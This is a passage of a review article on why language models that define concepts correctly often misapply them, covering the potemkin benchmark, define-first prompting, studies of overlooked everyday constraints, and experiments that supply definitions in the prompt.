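# Making language models apply concepts through their own explanations: prompting and training methods

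## The gap between explaining a concept and applying it

Large language models can often define a concept correctly and then misapply it. For example, when researchers asked GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then showed it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line so that the poem would be ABAB. GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

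The explanation–application gap is the difference between how often a model explains a concept correctly and how often it uses the concept correctly. A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its *weights* are the numbers stored in it by training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its *context* is the text it processes while answering, including the question, any instructions, and whatever it has already written. The *prompt* is the part of the context that a user or developer supplies. *Chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and it can influence the answer because it becomes part of the context. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights. A definition can therefore affect an answer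 either because it is stored in the weights or because it appears in the context.

### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, opened with the rhyme example and built a theory around it. The theory begins with why we trust exams for people, even though an exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject. They argue that we can do so because people misunderstand things in a small number of regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two exposes the mistake.

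An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that takes any string of text relevant to the concept, such as a possible definition or example, and labels it 1 for a valid use of the concept or 0 for an invalid one. Let f₀ be the correct interpretation and H the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings such that any interpretation in H that agrees with f₀ on those strings agrees with f₀ on all strings. A person who judges every string in a keystone correctly has therefore understood the concept.

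Let M be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. M may include interpretations that no person would hold, and one of those could match f₀ on the whole keystone but differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages, and each string on which the model differs from f₀ is a *potemkin*. Human exams are therefore valid tests of models if M is a subset of H. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the choice of keystone, and whether a given question is a keystone is a fact about people that has to be checked.

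### What the benchmark measured

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as the keystones in their benchmark. It covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as haiku and slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Nash equilibrium, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models, all from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025 and well behind the systems of late 2026.

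The researchers themselves graded each model's definition of each concept. If a definition passed, the model went on to three kinds of task. In *classification*, it decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some of the examples, and others came from recent poetry competitions, economics PhD students, and 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Psychologists labelled the posts for biases. In *constrained generation*, the model produced an instance that met extra conditions, for example a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which one player chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In *editing*, it changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

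The models defined concepts correctly in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%) but were much worse at applying them. The *potemkin rate*, the share of application questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly, was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

Those three numbers are not on the same scale. Classification is a yes/no task, so random guessing gets half the answers wrong, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing scores 1. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The researchers did not scale the generation and editing rates, so 0.40 there means that 40% were wrong.

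| Model | Classifying: potemkin rate | Classifying: wrong answers | Generating: wrong answers | Editing: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
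| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The doubling has a defensible purpose, but anyone who reads 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will overestimate the errors. It also makes classifying look like the hardest task, although it produced the fewest wrong answers. In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues report the overall classification rate as 0.44, which looks like a mistake because the seven rows above it are unchanged and average 0.55.

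The evidence behind the overall figures is also uneven. Game theory accounts for 630 of the 791 edits, so the editing rate mostly reflects performance in that domain. The generation rate is based on only 224 responses, one per model and concept, and the results vary widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all their game-theory constructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when writing examples of psychological biases.

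The results for the biases are the strangest. Models wrote and edited examples of them fairly well, yet misjudged between 31% and 41% of the Reddit cases. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since three psychologists voted on each case and whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is not clear-cut. The psychologists also saw a definition of the bias above each survey question, while the models got only its name. No condition in the study, including those in the appendices, puts a definition in the model's context when it has to apply the concept.

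### Would people do any better?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Some of their examples make this claim seem plausible. GPT-4o correctly stated the triangle inequality, that any two sides must add up to more than the third, but then gave 4 as the missing side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2. It also defined the haiku correctly, but completed the first line "___ man" with "Old", which leaves the line three syllables short.

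The study has no human baseline, since nobody gave students the 32 definitions and roughly 3,000 application questions. It supports the claim that the models' failures are alien with examples the researchers picked because, in their judgment, a person who knew the concept would not make such mistakes. But teachers often meet students who can recite a definition and cannot use it, and students who can produce examples but cannot state the rule are also common. If such people exist in any numbers, a definition is not a keystone for humans, and a model that defines well and applies badly is failing the way some people do. That would not change the error rates, but it would weaken the inference that the failures are alien.

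*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) later provided indirect support for this claim. In its experiments, changing a single word in an everyday problem about cause and effect, so that the right answer also changed, caused people and language models to make mistakes in similar places. The support is indirect because the problems did not ask for definitions.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. A teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before believing that the student knows it, so they enlarged the keystone to a correct definition plus *k* correct classifications, then checked whether the model also got all ten further classification questions right. On average, models passed this check for 0.19 of concepts with the definition alone and 0.40 with four correct classifications added. The researchers call the gain modest, although the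 pass rate more than doubled. Ten out of ten is also a strict standard, since a model that got each question right 72.5% of the time, independently, would meet it only about 4% of the time. Still, models that had defined a concept and classified four examples correctly made at least one mistake in the next ten more often than not.

### Incoherence and the automated lower bound

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea at all. To distinguish these cases, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether that text was an instance. A model might offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and then classify the pair as not a slant rhyme. The *incoherence score* is the share of such conflicts, doubled so that chance scores 1. Nine models produced 2,880 examples,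 and the average score was 0.22, which means about 11% of the answers conflicted.

That average covers two quite different groups. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so nearly a third of their verdicts contradicted their own examples. On game theory, Claude did slightly worse than chance. The other seven models scored 0.19 or less. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, scored 0.04. On psychological biases it never contradicted itself, although it disagreed with the psychologists on 41% of the Reddit cases. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. That fits GPT-4o well, but DeepSeek-R1 more likely has a consistent reading that differs from the annotators'.

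Their other procedure needs no human labels. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five more questions on the same concept, answers them, and writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions, and each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but marked that answer wrong when grading it.

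The rate was 0.62, doubled as before, so about 31% of the verdicts were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound. If the grader rightly rejects an answer, the model answered badly. If it wrongly rejects one, the model graded badly. A wrong answer that the grader accepts is never counted. This reasoning treats every mistake as conceptual, including mistakes of arithmetic or attention. A simpler concern is leniency. A grader that approved everything would be right on the sound answers and wrong on the spoiled ones, and would score exactly 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.86, is close to that, even though its incoherence score was only 0.09. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the worst incoherence scores but the best score on this test, 0.36, so the two tests do not seem to measure a single trait.

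### Explain-Query-Test

A few months before the potemkin study, *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) tried a version of the same idea, testing models on questions drawn from their own explanations. The model writes a detailed explanation of a concept, then uses only that text to write multiple-choice questions with an answer key. It then answers the questions in a fresh prompt without the explanation, so that it can't simply look up the answers.

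Researchers took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subject categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and tested five models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. Accuracy was lower than on the original MMLU-Pro questions, and it fell most in subjects where the models had started high, such as biology and psychology. The researchers interpreted this as a gap between explaining and comprehending.

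The test supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. The model writes the answer key, so an answer marked wrong may be correct and the key wrong. The questions also mostly test factual recall. In the published sample, on graph theory, GPT-4o had to pick out the true statements from a list of ten, one of which was about the field's origin in Euler's bridge problem. Recalling what one wrote about graph theory differs from applying graph theory to a new case, which the potemkin tasks at least try to test.

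Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro also paraphrased each question three times and scored the stability of the answers as 1 − (distinct answers − 1) / (total answers). They describe 0 as the score when every answer differs, but with four answers the formula cannot go below 0.25. The average scores ranged from 0.85 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.97 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These high scores fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that even the best models struggle to stay consistent.

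Their abstract also claims that accuracy on the self-made questions "correlates strongly" with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, and so could be used to rank models without any outside test. The body of the paper reports r = 0.361 (p = 0.003) and calls the results "moderately correlated". At that level, accuracy on one explains about 13% of the variance in the other. The relationship is probably real, but it is far too weak for the self-made questions to replace a benchmark.

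### Newer measurements

The gap persists in models newer than those of 2024, although the evidence for them is patchier. In a simulated market where sellers choose their positions, *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in only 1 of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better. In one condition it described and carried out correct strategies at the same rate, 25.9%, though equal averages don't rule out cases where it described the right strategy and made the wrong move. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had three frontier models work out an invented law of nature and then calculate with it. No model passed every stage in any of the 15 trials. Typically a model named the exponential decay correctly but then computed its numbers from ordinary physics.

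The most suggestive recent evidence concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and how they will act on it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on short social scenarios with two-option questions. The model recognised what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model was biased towards the wrong option. Adding a reminder of the character's mental state to the prompt raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%.

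The potemkin benchmark and Explain-Query-Test could not have found such an effect, because both ask for the explanation and the application in separate prompts. A model that has just defined the ABAB rhyme scheme in one query starts the next without that text and has to rely on its weights. The obvious remedy is to ask for the definition first and leave it in the context, though the model may still not apply what it has just explained.

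## Asking the model for a definition before the answer

Define-first prompting asks a model to write a definition or principle and then answer with that text in its context. For a concept c, such as slant rhyme, and an item x, such as a pair of words, a model asked directly gives the answer a with probability p(a | c, x). With define-first prompting, the model first writes a definition D, and then gives the answer a with probability p(a | D, c, x). The weights are the same in both cases, so any difference in the answer comes from D, the instruction to write it, or random variation.

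The method can use two prompts or one. With two, the first contains only the concept, so the model writes the definition before it receives the item. With one, the prompt contains the concept, the item and the instruction to define the concept. This takes one model call instead of two, but the item is already in the context when the model writes the definition, so a model that is already more likely to give one answer can skew the definition to fit it.

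Either way, accuracy splits into two parts:

P(correct) = P(D right) × P(correct | D right) + P(D wrong) × P(correct | D wrong)

In the potemkin study, models wrote correct definitions 94.2% of the time, so wrong definitions can account for at most about 6 percentage points of error. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on how well a model answers once it has a correct definition.

### One slant rhyme, four prompts

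Mancoridis and colleagues included slant rhyme among their concepts and summarised it as a near rhyme with similar but not identical sounds. "Time" and "mine" qualify because they share a vowel and end in similar but different consonants. The table shows four ways to prompt a model to judge whether this pair is a slant rhyme, with an invented response to illustrate each.

| Prompt | What the model writes before its verdict | What can still go wrong |
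|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Nothing | The weights have to supply the meaning of "slant rhyme" and the sounds of both words at once |
| "Think step by step" | Some reasoning, perhaps that "time" and "mine" end in different consonants | The reasoning may test for a perfect rhyme and never mention what makes a rhyme slant |
| Own definition first | "A slant rhyme pairs words whose final sounds are similar but not identical" | Nothing forces the verdict to follow from the definition |
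| Own definition, then a check of each condition | The definition, then: similar final sounds, yes (same vowel); not identical, yes (m and n differ) | The model may get a check wrong, or the definition may be too loose to check |

GPT-4o's failure with the ABAB poem suggests that the fourth prompt could help. The model could recognize that "soft" does not rhyme with "out" but did not use that fact when choosing the word. An instruction to check the rhyme would have put that fact in the context, but only after the model had proposed a word, so the prompt would also have had to allow the model to replace it.

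The answer to the fourth prompt depends on how precise the definition is. "Time" and "lime" rhyme perfectly, so they are not a slant rhyme. But the whole words sound similar without being identical, so a model that applied the short summary literally could accept them. A grader might reasonably pass a definition that is too loose to classify examples like this one.

"Time" and "lime" also make a good control for "time" and "mine", because the two pairs are nearly identical but the concept does not apply to "time" and "lime". A model that answers yes to every pair gets "time" and "mine" right and the control wrong. The differences between these prompts are also less clear for the many current models that write a long chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, since that text may already include a definition.

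### Where the method came from

Define-first prompting grew out of several techniques from the early 2020s. Liu and colleagues proposed generated-knowledge prompting in 2021. In this method, a model writes general statements relevant to a question, and a second prompt combines those statements with the question. In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed recitation, in which a model writes out a relevant passage from memory before answering a factual question.

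The most similar method is Step-Back Prompting, which Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. If a question asks what happens to the pressure of a gas when its temperature and volume change, the model first answers a more general question about which principle applies by writing down the ideal gas law, and then works out the answer. Zheng and colleagues reported that the method raised PaLM 2's scores by 7 percentage points on MMLU physics questions and 11 on chemistry questions.

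Those gains are sizeable, but they come from exam questions that call for a principle, so they don't show whether the same prompt makes a model apply principles where they don't belong. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) point out in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* that reports on such prompts rarely check this. Their own study does, and it is the most informative test so far.

### Why writing a definition out might help

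The standard explanation for these gains is recall. A model may store a fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it in the form a question needs. If it writes the fact out first, the fact enters the context, where the model can use it like any other text.

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. The models could state an attribute such as a person's birth month, but they did badly on simple yes/no questions that depended on it, such as whether the month was even. They did well only if they wrote the month down before answering and had also practised doing so in training. This is a problem for define-first prompting, which asks a model to write a definition before answering but doesn't train it to do so.

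In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in much larger models, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their definition, a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact when the prompt contains the passage leading up to it, which imitates the conditions of training. The model *knows* the fact if it also correctly answers four ordinary questions about it. Two ask in the original direction (for example, where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (for example, which band first played at the Boardwalk club?).

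GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out reasoning before the answer. Across models, this reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall without it. It helped most with obscure facts and reversed questions.

However, a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would fail to "know" about 28% of the facts, because 0.92⁴ is about 0.72. Some of the recall gap may therefore come from the stricter test for knowing. The evidence that thinking helps is stronger, since models faced the same four questions with and without it.

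Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, showed how much the form of a request can matter. They trained two copies of a small model in two stages. In the first, one copy saw a set of facts only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second, both copies learned the capitals of new invented countries in the same way, from statements alone.

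Both copies could then complete the statement "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new facts. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the first copy got 0.0% right and the second 97.7%. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts did not raise its score. Earlier practice with the other forms helped even when the practice answers were wrong, so the second copy had learned something about how to respond to a request that did not depend on any particular fact.

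For the first copy, accuracy depended mostly on the last few words before the answer. Rewriting the list entry so that it ended in "is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. This suggests a possible mechanism for recitation, in which a model may retrieve a fact by restating the question in the form in which it learned the fact. However, the researchers supplied the rewritten requests themselves and did not test whether a model could produce them. Most of the experiments used a model with 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Large models have seen most common question forms in training, so they should fail this abruptly less often.

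Recall can also depend on very little text. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's response with the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. A random first token made every model worse.

The cue comes from the answer key, so nobody could use it in practice. When Sok and colleagues searched for a good opening without the key, they gained little, because the models preferred their own wrong starts. Define-first prompting has the same weakness, because the model writes its own opening text and a wrong start can influence its answer as strongly as a right one.

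All of this evidence concerns facts such as capitals and concert venues. A model must also apply a definition after retrieving it, so it can fail in another way. Writing out the definition should help if a yes/no question about "time" and "mine" doesn't lead the model to use it, but adds nothing if the model already uses it and misjudges the sounds.

### Tests that come close

The direct test would be to run the potemkin benchmark with and without the model's own definition in its context. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published this comparison. Several studies come close, but each differs from it in an important way.

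Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, had models define labels before applying them, in tasks such as spotting hate speech and sorting posts about mental health. For each new text, the researchers retrieved the most similar training examples for every label. The model wrote a definition of each label from those examples, then classified the text. These definitions often worked better than ones written by experts.

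The model wrote its definitions from labelled examples chosen for their similarity to the text in question, so the gain may come more from those examples than from writing a definition first.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* had models state principles on their own before making decisions in a simulated market. The market is based on the work of the economist Harold Hotelling, and customers weigh a seller's price against the trip to get there. One prompt, "principled separation", told models to state the principles, generate predictions from them, and then decide. GPT-5.2 graded every response from 0 to 10. Averaged over eight questions, the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's score by 0.31 points and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40, with GPT-4.1-mini doing worse on every question.

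For three of the questions, the grader also recorded whether each response identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. Without the prompt, GPT-5-mini identified the right principle 37.0% of the time and applied it correctly 18.5% of the time. With the prompt, both rates were 25.9%. The claim that the prompt "fully closes" GPT-5-mini's gap between identifying and applying the principle is based on these figures.

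Each rate is based on only 27 responses (three questions, each in three wordings, repeated three times). Correct execution rose from 5 responses to 7, while correct identification fell from 10 to 7. The drop in identification therefore closed more of the gap than the improvement in execution.

The gap also closed only on average. The same table still lists a gap of 14.8% (4 responses) under the prompt. The counts add up across the study's conditions only if that row records responses with the right principle and the wrong execution. On that reading, 4 of the 7 responses that identified the right principle still failed to apply it, compared with 8 of 10 without the prompt. That may be an improvement, but with so few responses, a change of this size could easily be chance. The same reading also means that 4 of the 7 correct executions came from responses that had not identified the right principle.

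The largest of these tests is in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Its 60 tasks cover five sciences, and each requires the model to recover a hidden quantity and then use a textbook formula. In one, the model must work out the room temperature and the rate of cooling from a few readings, then apply Newton's law of cooling to predict when an object will reach a given temperature.

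The main finding is that GPT-5.2 often stopped deriving the answer from the formula when the researchers added ten examples of inputs and correct outputs to the prompt. It fitted a pattern to the examples instead, even though the same formula had generated them. As a remedy, the researchers tried having the model state the formula before it saw the examples.

| Field | No examples | Ten examples | Formula first, then ten examples |
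|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 75.4% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 70.0% |
| Average | 73.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% |

Stating the formula first recovered less than 3 of the 15.7 points that GPT-5.2 lost in economics. With 240 trials per field in the formula-first condition, a difference of that size is within the noise. Stating the formula made almost no difference on average across the five fields.

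The experiment had no condition with the formula but without the examples, which would have been the closest match to define-first prompting. Such a prompt might have added little in economics, because GPT-5.2 already derived its answer from a formula in all 600 trials without examples.

In geoscience, 87% of the responses without examples invoked the correct law, but about half of those then used wrong numbers and got the answer wrong. The questions may be partly at fault. In one task about sediment settling in water, the model took a "depth shift" to mean a shorter fall, while the answer key had a longer one, and accuracy rose from 26% to 100% once examples showed the convention. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that writing down the right rule does not guarantee applying it correctly.

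Jang, Park and colleagues also replaced the scientific vocabulary in their tasks with made-up terms but kept the mathematics the same. Without examples, accuracy fell to between 2.5% and 13.8%, depending on the field. GPT-5.2 apparently finds the formula by recognising words such as "Cournot" or "half-life". Define-first prompting supplies such a word because someone has to name the concept to define, but in many real problems nobody names it.

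### What happens when nobody names the rule

Li, Krishnan and Padman study how models answer a question that circulated widely in early 2026, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models said to walk, overlooking that the car has to be there. The models surely know what a car wash is for, so the failure looks like a gap between knowing something and using it.

To find out whether a right answer reflects that knowledge or just a cautious habit, Li and colleagues wrote four matched versions of each of 100 everyday scenarios. The car wash illustrates the design:

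| Condition | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A hidden requirement applies | You want to wash your car, and the car wash is close by |
| Removed | The requirement no longer applies, but the tempting cue stays | You want to pay a bill at the car wash, which is close by |
| Explicit | The Active version plus one sentence that states the requirement | The same, plus "The car must be at the car wash" |
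| Salience control | The Active version plus a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place | The same, plus "The car wash opened last year" |

The Removed version is a paired control, because a model that always answers "drive" gets the Active version right and the Removed version wrong. An extra sentence might help by drawing attention to part of the question, whatever the sentence says. The salience control uses neutral filler to measure how much of a gain comes from that.

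Li and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 and early 2026. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Active | Removed | Explicit | Salience control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 62.7% |
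| Average of all 14 | 83.1% | 73.1% | 93.4% | 75.8% |

Seven models did at least 10 points better on Active than on Removed questions, so they tended to respect a requirement even when there was none. Two models, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, showed the opposite tendency. The other five scored about the same on both. Claude Opus 4.6 would rank well above GPT-5.4 on Active questions alone, but GPT-5.4 did much better on the controls.

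Stating the requirement raised accuracy by about 10 points compared with the plain question. Li and colleagues' main measure, the Explicit score minus the salience-control score, gives a larger average gain of about 18 points. It overstates the benefit because the control's filler sentence lowered accuracy in all 14 models, by about 7 points on average.

The paper's interpretation of Gemini 3 Pro's result is wrong for the same reason. It attributes a large apparent gain entirely to added salience, but the model's accuracy rose only from 90.7% to 91.0%, so there was almost no gain to explain.

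### Listing preconditions raises one score and sinks the other

Li and colleagues then tested ten of the models with each of four instructions added to the start of the prompt, for 40 combinations of model and prompt. The first instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning. The second asked the model to list the preconditions of the task, which is the closest of the four to writing a definition and checking its conditions. The third asked it to break the goal into parts, and the fourth asked it to imagine that the salient object was absent.

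The paper defines its measure of damage, "pair harm", in two ways. In the main text it is the increase in the difference between Active and Removed accuracy, and in the appendix it is the fall in Removed accuracy. The published averages for the first three prompts match the appendix figures, so pair harm here means the fall in Removed accuracy.

| Prompt | Change on Active | Change on Removed | Share of cases that must be Active to break even |
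|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +1.2 points | −47.5 points | 98% |
| List preconditions | +4.3 points | −42.3 points | 91% |
| Break down the goal | +3.4 points | −45.8 points | 93% |
| Imagine the object absent | +2.0 points | −43.6 points | 96% |

Before the prompt to list preconditions, the ten models averaged 84.2% on Active questions and 71.5% on Removed ones. Adding the changes from the prompt gives about 88.4% and 29.2%. The difference between the two scores grows from 12.7 to 59.3 points, and this increase of 4.3 + 42.3 = 46.6 points is the value the main-text definition would give.

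On an even mix of the two kinds of question, the prompt lowers overall accuracy by (42.3 − 4.3) / 2 = 19 points. If a share s of the questions is Active, the gains and losses cancel when 4.3 × s = 42.3 × (1 − s), so s is about 0.91. The prompt therefore improves overall accuracy only if the hidden requirement applies in more than about 91% of the questions.

None of the 40 combinations improved Active accuracy without lowering Removed accuracy. Llama 4 got worse on Active questions with all four prompts. An evaluation with only Active questions would have shown small gains for most models but not the drop in Removed accuracy.

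Li and colleagues' explanation is that the prompts make models mention the requirement nearly every time, whether or not it applies. They estimate that the prompts raised the share of responses mentioning it from 30–50% to 84–96%, and that models usually give the cautious answer when they mention it. They also report that at least 91% of correct answers mentioned the requirement, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure would be high anyway when nearly all responses mention it.

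Four models with built-in thinking gave more extreme results. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on Removed questions fell from 60.4% without thinking to between 0% and 4% with it, while its accuracy on Active questions hardly changed. The other three scored 22% or less on Removed questions. Setting the models to think more made little difference, but this comparison was limited because the setting had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and could not go below 1,024 tokens for Claude.

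Caution alone is unlikely to explain why a capable model's accuracy falls to nearly zero when it thinks. Some of the Removed questions may still imply the requirement, or the marking may be faulty. One model, Qwen3-32B, marked all 208,000 responses in the study, and the appendix lists one Removed accuracy as −0.02, which is impossible. But GPT-5.4 got 79% of the Removed questions right without thinking, so most of them must have a findable answer. The direction of the effect is probably right, but an independent check of the Removed questions would make its size much easier to trust.

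### Looking inside the models

Li and colleagues also asked whether the models fail because they lack the information or because they do not use it. This required models with public weights, so they chose Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. At each position in a text, a network computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict what comes next. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in that state.

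The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to tell Active from Removed questions, with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues conclude that both models represent whether the requirement applies. But the two versions of a question are worded differently, so the probes might be detecting the wording rather than the meaning. The probes' outputs also correlated only weakly with the models' answers, at 0.125 and 0.224, below the 0.30 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

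*Activation patching* tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. The researchers ran the Explicit version of a question, saved the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and inserted it while the model processed the Active version. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the right answer, in *nats* (units of natural log-odds).

In Qwen3-14B, the preference rose from 1.40 to 7.78 nats, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by almost 600. Inserting the same state into the Removed version lowered the preference by only 0.84 nats, just inside the paper's limit of 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the insertion had almost no effect on either version.

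For Qwen3-14B, this is good evidence that the right internal state can correct the Active answer without making the Removed answer wrong, which no prompt managed. The evidence is narrow, though, because Qwen3-14B was already one of the balanced models, and the researchers did not examine the internals of any of the seven models that over-applied requirements. They conclude that the remedy must change the model's internal processing, not its prompt. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it goes well beyond evidence from one layer in each of two models.

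### Prerequisites and definitions

The constraint study covers scenario prerequisites, such as having the car at the car wash, but not concept definitions. There are reasons to expect that asking for a definition first does less damage than asking for preconditions. A list of preconditions is open-ended, so a model told to look for them will come up with some that do not apply. A definition has a fixed set of conditions, and checking them can just as well show that the concept does not apply.

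Writing a definition first could still bias the model toward saying yes. A model that has just written that slant rhymes have similar sounds may accept "time" and "lime" because they sound similar, even though they are a perfect rhyme. The potemkin benchmark is well suited to testing how often this happens. For each literary and game-theoretic concept, Mancoridis and colleagues collected five true instances and five false ones, and they have made the data public. Someone could put the same questions to a model with and without its own definition in the context, and report accuracy on true and false instances separately. If the definition improves the model's judgment, accuracy should rise on at least one set without falling on the other. If it only makes the model more likely to say yes, accuracy will rise on the true instances and fall on the false ones.

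## Putting a correct definition in the prompt

A supplied definition is one that someone other than the answering model puts in the prompt, such as a contract clause or an entry in a coding manual. The model then doesn't have to recall what the term means, so the errors that remain set a rough limit on what define-first prompting can achieve. If a model misjudges slant rhymes even with a correct definition in the prompt, writing its own is unlikely to help, because its definition can't be more correct than the supplied one. The limit is rough because a model may respond better to its own wording than to an expert's.

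### Splitting up the errors

Suppose a model answers a set of questions twice, first without the definition and then with it. Let F be the number of wrong answers that the definition fixes, R the number that stay wrong, and S the number of right answers that it spoils. Then:

errors before = F + R

errors after = R + S

The net gain, F − S, doesn't show how much changed in each direction. F estimates how many errors came from a missing definition. R counts the errors that remain when the definition is in the prompt. In these cases, the model may have either ignored the definition or used it and reached the wrong conclusion. To tell which, researchers have to change the definition and see whether the answer changes.

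| Error | Example: is "time" and "lime" a slant rhyme? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definition | The model thinks any rhyme counts, so it says yes | A correct definition fixes the answer |
| Definition unused | The prompt rules out identical final sounds, but the model still goes by its old idea and says yes | Changing the definition leaves the answer the same |
| Definition misused | The model compares the whole words, which differ, and says yes | Changing the definition changes the answer, but not to the right one |

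R is an upper estimate of failure to apply the definition, because some of the errors it includes have other causes. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), which deals with coding manuals, lists two: the written rules may not cover the distinction in question, or the reference label may be ambiguous or inconsistent with the rules.

### Holding the knowledge fixed

Ordinary benchmarks can't separate these errors well, because questions that demand more application usually demand different knowledge too. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, built questions that avoid this problem. They began with 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 sort them by how much application they require:

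- **A0:** the remembered fact is itself the answer.
- **A1:** the question states how the fact bears on the case.
- **A2:** one rule applies, but the model has to judge whether the case meets its condition.
- **A3:** two or more rules compete, and the model has to decide which one governs the case.

In an invented example, a rule lets buyers return goods within 14 days, except goods made to order. An A0 question asks how many days a buyer has. An A2 question describes a parcel that the buyer posted on day 13 and that arrived on day 16. An A3 question describes a standard sofa in a fabric that the buyer chose, so the model has to decide whether the rule or the exception applies. In the Korean benchmarks, 61.1% of the questions were A0, so their scores mostly reflect recall.

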